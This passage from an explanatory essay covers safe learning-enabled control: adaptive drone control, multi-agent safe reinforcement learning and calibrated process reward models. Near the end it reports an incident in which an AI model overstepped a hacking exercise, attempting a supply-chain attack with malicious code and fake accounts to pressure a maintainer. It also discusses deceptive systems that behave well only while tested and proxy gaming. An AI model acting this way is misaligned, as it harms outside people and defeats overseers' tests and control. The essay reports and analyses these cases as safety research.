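The stability theorem in Tang and colleagues covers a machine whose equations of motion are known apart from the disturbance. The disturbance must have the form Y(x)a with constant weights. The machine must be *fully actuated*, meaning that its controls can produce any combination of forces and rotations directly. The learned features may differ from the true ones by at most δ, at every state. Under these conditions the tracking error eventually falls to at most

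γ δ ‖a‖ / λ_min(K)

where λ_min(K) is the weakest feedback gain and γ depends on another controller setting. With perfect features δ is zero, and so is the final error. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.2, ‖a‖ = 1 and a gain of 5, the final error is at most 0.02.

These conditions are hard for a real drone to meet. An ordinary quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways, so it is not fully actuated. A gusting wind keeps changing the weights while the controller is still learning them. A builder also cannot directly measure δ, because that would require the true features. Other forms of adaptive control have modifications that handle imperfect features better, but Tang and colleagues leave extending them to mirror descent for future work.

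The test simulated a simplified quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and, unlike a real one, is fully actuated. The wind blew horizontally, and its drag grew with the square of the relative air speed. Training used winds of up to 6 metres per second. Each controller then flew a double loop for ten seconds. The comparison controller was trained the same way but with p fixed at 2, while training produced p = 2.2 for the new one.

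| Wind (m/s) | Error, p = 2 | Error, p = 2.2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0171 | 0.0095 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.0443 | 0.0172 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.0910 | 0.0303 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.1738 | 0.0483 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.2746 | 0.0714 | 74% |

Tang and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of roughly 50% or more at every wind speed, which slightly overstates the result at 2 metres per second. The unit is a larger uncertainty, because they call the figures root-mean-square errors but print a formula with no square root. If the figures are mean squared errors, the root-mean-square error fell by only 25% to 49%. Either way, the new controller did better at every speed, and its advantage grew in winds stronger than any in training. In the 8-metre-per-second wind, the comparison controller lost the path after the first loop. The table covers a single path and gives no spread over repeated training runs, so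 it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on chance in training.

Flaherty's article also mentions real-world experiments, but the paper contains only simulations. The hardware evidence comes from student projects in the lab. In *Implementing Control-oriented Meta-learning on Hardware*, Sohn (2024) extended the earlier gradient-based method to three dimensions and flew it on a hexarotor, a drone with six rotors, where it outperformed a traditional controller in wind. McKinney, Tang and Azizan tested the mirror-descent version on a hexarotor in *An Empirical Analysis of Control-Oriented Meta-Learning Using Automated Mirror Descent* and report "significantly improved performance" over common flight controllers. That comparison supports meta-learning in general, but isolating the benefit of mirror descent would require a flight against the same controller with p fixed at 2.

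### The wall example with an uncertain wind

Return to the robot that drives toward a wall at position 10. A wind w now pushes it toward the wall, so its dynamics are ẋ = u + w. Suppose the robot knows only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second. To be safe in every such wind, the projection layer has to allow for the strongest:

u ≤ 10 − x − 0.6

If the true wind is 0.5 and the robot always commands the maximum, it moves at 9.9 − x metres per second. It slows down as it approaches 9.9 and stays there, 0.1 metres from the wall. A wind of 0.4, the least efficient case in the interval, would leave it 0.2 metres from the wall. A narrower interval would reduce this gap, so good adaptation can make a safe robot more useful.

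The guarantee now depends on the interval containing the true wind. If the true wind is 0.8, the same limit lets the robot move at 10.2 − x. Starting from x = 9, it hits the wall after about 1.8 seconds.

An error in the estimated position has a similar effect. If the estimate x̂ may be off by 0.2 metres, the limit becomes u ≤ 10 − x̂ − 0.2 − 0.6. The monitor should raise this 0.2-metre margin when the camera images become unfamiliar. But neighborhood consistency and curvature sketches give scores rather than errors in metres, so the builder has to calibrate them on images for which the true position is known. Those images may not include the conditions that cause the largest errors.

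The adaptive controller also doesn't supply the interval for the wind. It produces a single estimate, and its theorem concerns the tracking error, not the error in the estimate. The estimate may settle on the wrong weights, as long as they reproduce the force along the path the drone flies. On a different path toward a wall, those weights could then give the wrong force.

None of HardNet, PS2-RL, ATOM-CBF and the mirror-descent controller combines constraints, monitoring and adaptation. ATOM-CBF comes closest, with both constraints and monitoring, but it does not update its model of the dynamics. The mirror-descent controller learns changed dynamics but has no monitor or safety constraint.

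Connecting the adaptive rule directly to the projection layer can make the robot unsafe. Suppose the robot's target is at 11, behind the wall, and the layer holds it at 9.9. The tracking error stays at −1.1. The adaptive rule doesn't account for the layer, so it responds to this error as if the wind were weaker than estimated. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate falls from 0.5 to below 0.4 in a tenth of a second. If the layer takes its wind interval from that estimate, plus or minus 0.1, the interval no longer contains the true wind. The limit keeps loosening while the layer blocks the robot, until the robot drives into the wall. Pausing adaptation whenever the layer intervenes would prevent this, as would estimating the wind from the difference between the commanded and measured speeds, which stays at 0.5 whether or not the layer has changed the command.

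## How far the methods reach beyond a single robot

The dangers in the examples so far were walls and wind, which don't make decisions. The Azizan lab has also worked on groups of agents that act at the same time, and on language models.

### Agents whose safe actions depend on one another

Suppose two drones charge from one circuit that trips above 10 kilowatts. The second drone may draw at most 3 kilowatts when the first draws 7, but up to 8 when the first draws 2. Capping each drone at 5 kilowatts would keep the circuit from tripping, but half the capacity would go unused whenever one drone was away.

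Li and Azizan handle shared limits by giving every agent two policies. The safety policy only tries to keep the group within its limits, while the task policy pursues reward. They judge the safety policies by a *safety value*, the lowest discounted margin the group will ever reach:

V(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ)

Here h is zero or positive whenever the group is within its limits, xₜ is the state after t steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If h takes the values 4, 1 and −2 and then recovers, and γ is 0.9, the discounted values are 3.6, 0.81 and −1.46, so V is −1.46. Discounting never changes the sign of h, so V is negative exactly when the group will break a limit at some point.

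Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents take turns improving their safety policies. Each picks the action with the highest safety value while the others' policies stay fixed.
2. The computer finds the states where V is zero or positive. These form a control-invariant set.
3. Inside that set, the agents take turns improving their task policies. Each may pick only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the group safe.
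4. Outside the set, the task policies copy the safety policies.

Taking turns saves computation. With six drones and ten actions each, the procedure compares 60 options per state in each round instead of a million. It also never leaves an agent without a permitted action, because the safety value never falls from one round to the next and the agent can always keep the action it had. PS2-RL's backup policy plays a similar role for a single robot.

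The procedure ends at a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can raise the group's reward by changing only its own policy without breaking a shared limit. The group may still be far from its best result. Suppose the first drone has an urgent parcel, so each kilowatt it draws earns 2 points, while each kilowatt for the second earns 1. If each draws 5 kilowatts, the group earns 15 points. The first drone can't draw more without tripping the circuit, and the second would lower the total by drawing less. Giving all 10 kilowatts to the first would earn 20 points, but both drones would have to change at once.

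Safety has the same weakness. The region the agents learn to keep safe depends on their starting policies and the order of their turns, and it may be smaller than the largest possible one. Outside this region, they stop pursuing reward and only try to limit violations, even in states that a better-coordinated group could have kept safe.

The convergence proof also assumes that every agent's policy can use the full state of the group. Li and Azizan extend the result to random dynamics by requiring safety under every possible outcome. If wind gusts could reach any strength, probably no state of a drone fleet would count as safe.

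For larger problems, Li and Azizan built MADAC, a deep-learning version in which neural networks estimate the safety values. MADAC enforces the limits through an adjustable penalty, which makes them soft constraints. Li and Azizan acknowledge that it generally loses the strict convergence guarantee.

They tested MADAC on three simulated robots, and the "agents" were groups of joints in a single body. HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner, has six motorized joints, which they divided between two or three agents. The robot had to run as fast as possible without tipping its torso too far or exceeding a maximum speed. Across six such set-ups, with five training runs each, MADAC earned much higher rewards than two earlier safe-learning methods and generally broke the limits no more often. On a four-legged robot, it earned about as much as a method that ignores the limits, with far fewer violations.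 On HalfCheetah, however, it broke the limits heavily early in training, before it learned to slow down, which would be undesirable on a real robot.

In simulation, the joints of one robot have perfect information about one another, so the tests provide little evidence about drones that lose radio contact.

### Scoring a language model's reasoning

A language model can often do better on a hard problem by writing many solutions and keeping the best one. To choose among them, developers use a *process reward model*, a second network that scores a solution step by step. The score is often read as the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that even leading process reward models often overestimate this probability, especially for weaker language models and unfamiliar problems. One reason is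 that the probability depends on which language model will finish the solution, and the process reward model doesn't receive that information.

Park, Greenewald, Azizan and colleagues corrected the scores with measured success rates. They took 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and had a language model write several solutions to each. The model then wrote multiple independent continuations from each intermediate step. If 3 out of 10 continuations reach the right answer, the estimated chance of success from that step is 0.3.

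They then gave the process reward model a new output layer that predicts *quantiles* of this chance. The 10% quantile is a deliberately low estimate, which the true chance should fall below only 10% of the time. To learn the quantile β, training minimizes

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

where p is the measured chance and r the prediction. At β = 0.1, predicting 0.2 too high costs 0.18, while predicting 0.2 too low costs only 0.02.

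The tests used six small language models and two sets of problems. MATH500 resembles the calibration questions, while the AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 are much harder. On MATH500, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) fell from 0.10–0.24 to 0.07–0.13. On AIME, it fell from 0.19–0.41 to below 0.08.

The AIME result is less impressive than it looks because the weakest model solves fewer than 1% of these problems, so a predictor that always answered "almost zero" would also get an excellent Brier score. On a different measure that weights each level of confidence equally, errors on AIME were still 0.13 to 0.40 after calibration. On MATH500, this error rose slightly for two of the six models. Calibration clearly reduced overconfidence, but the scores on unfamiliar problems still need caution.

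The corrected scores decide how many solutions the language model writes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one success with probability C, the model needs about

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With C = 0.99, a question with p = 0.5 gets 7 attempts and one with p = 0.1 gets 44. Overconfidence is costly here. If the score is 0.5 but the true chance is 0.1, the 7 attempts contain a correct answer only 52% of the time. That is why Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile as p. They also cap the number of attempts at 64, so every question with an estimate below about 0.07 gets the maximum.

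On MATH500, the adaptive method lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points and cut the number of attempts by between a third and three quarters.

| Language model | Accuracy, 1 attempt | Accuracy, 64 attempts | Accuracy, adaptive | Share of the 64 attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% |
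| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |

With the original, uncalibrated scores, the same formula allowed only about one attempt per question, and accuracy fell back to the single-attempt level.

On AIME the method used 91% to 100% of the attempts, as it should when nearly every question is hard, so it saved almost nothing. It did save computation on AIME with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and drops the weakest at each step. In one version, five of the six models needed 26% to 65% of the usual computation. Accuracy rose for three of those five, stayed level for one and fell for one, but with only 60 questions these differences may be due to chance.

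For safety, it may be more useful to stop when the score is low. Park and colleagues mention that a system could answer "I don't know" or pass the question to a stronger model, but in their experiments they gave the hardest questions the most computation. They tested only mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and left code generation and agents for future work.

### What carries over to wider AI safety

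The lab's robots and language models fail in similar ways. A neural network that processes camera images makes errors on a snowy landing pad, and a process reward model is most overconfident on problems unlike those it was trained on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a survey of large general-purpose models, treats uncertainty, changes in the data and alignment as connected problems.

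Funders have seen the connection too. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, helped fund the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, whose standard underlies the four questions for builders. Azizan's CAREER award comes from a different program. Neither the multi-agent paper nor the calibration paper takes a position on catastrophic risk or AI regulation, and Azizan's views on them can't be inferred from the lab's choice of technical problems.

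Yang and colleagues define reliability as performing the intended functions accurately and consistently, including in unfamiliar conditions. They define responsibility separately, as behaving in line with ethical principles and the values of society, which even a very reliable system can fail to do.

A 2026 incident shows why the difference matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating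 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

AISI defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including respecting its limits. By that definition, a drone that hits a wall because snow interfered with its camera would also be misaligned. The term *misalignment* is more useful here if it means only the pursuit of aims that the developers or users did not intend. A system can be misaligned in this sense and still be highly competent, unlike the drone, which fails at its intended task.

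The follow-up experiments help to tell the two apart. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. The model's reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, which resembles an error of perception, such as a drone's estimate that puts a wall too far away. But a simple mistake is an unlikely explanation, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A more accurate picture of the situation would probably not have prevented those attacks. This doesn't settle what the model was aiming at, since its answer to a direct question may play no part in how it chooses an action. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies.

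Azizan's methods would have helped with only part of this problem. A hard constraint that blocked every connection outside the test network would have stopped the attack, regardless of the model's goal. But an agent that contributes to software projects must be able to submit code, and no simple inequality separates a legitimate contribution from a malicious one. An uncertainty monitor might not have raised an alarm, because a model can be confident and accurate while doing harm. A process reward model trained only to predict whether the agent obtains the data could even give the attack a high score.

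### Specifying harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs of safety to general AI systems, using three components. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. PS2-RL fits this pattern on a small scale. Its equations of motion are the world model, its position limits are the specification, and its proof, together with a check during operation, serves as the verifier.

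One argument for the proposal is that tests cannot rule out deception. A deceptive AI system could detect a test and behave well only until it ends, whereas snow falls whether or not anyone is testing the drone.

The difficulty is writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for controllers, but acknowledge that the task gets harder as systems become more general. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints, might track it well under normal conditions, but a capable system optimizing for fewer complaints could find ways to lower the number without reducing the harm.

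They also consider forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful. This would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which could be hard. For example, Mythos 5's reasoning during the exercise contradicted its answers to direct questions, and a verifier would need to know which, if either, to treat as the model's belief.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have to formalize what a system should do, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results. Both points are fair, but neither provides a definition of harm that people accept, and a system proven to meet the wrong specification would still be unsafe.

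A similar objection to the world model is that the world may be too complex to describe accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, which a drone that updates its commands 50 times a second would reach in 20 seconds.

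The proposal is more convincing for narrow limits. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that provably cannot be logged in to without the right credentials. They also note that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct behavior for its object detector. Similarly, engineers can write the rule about staying two metres from a wall without a general definition of harm, but they have to identify the danger in advance.
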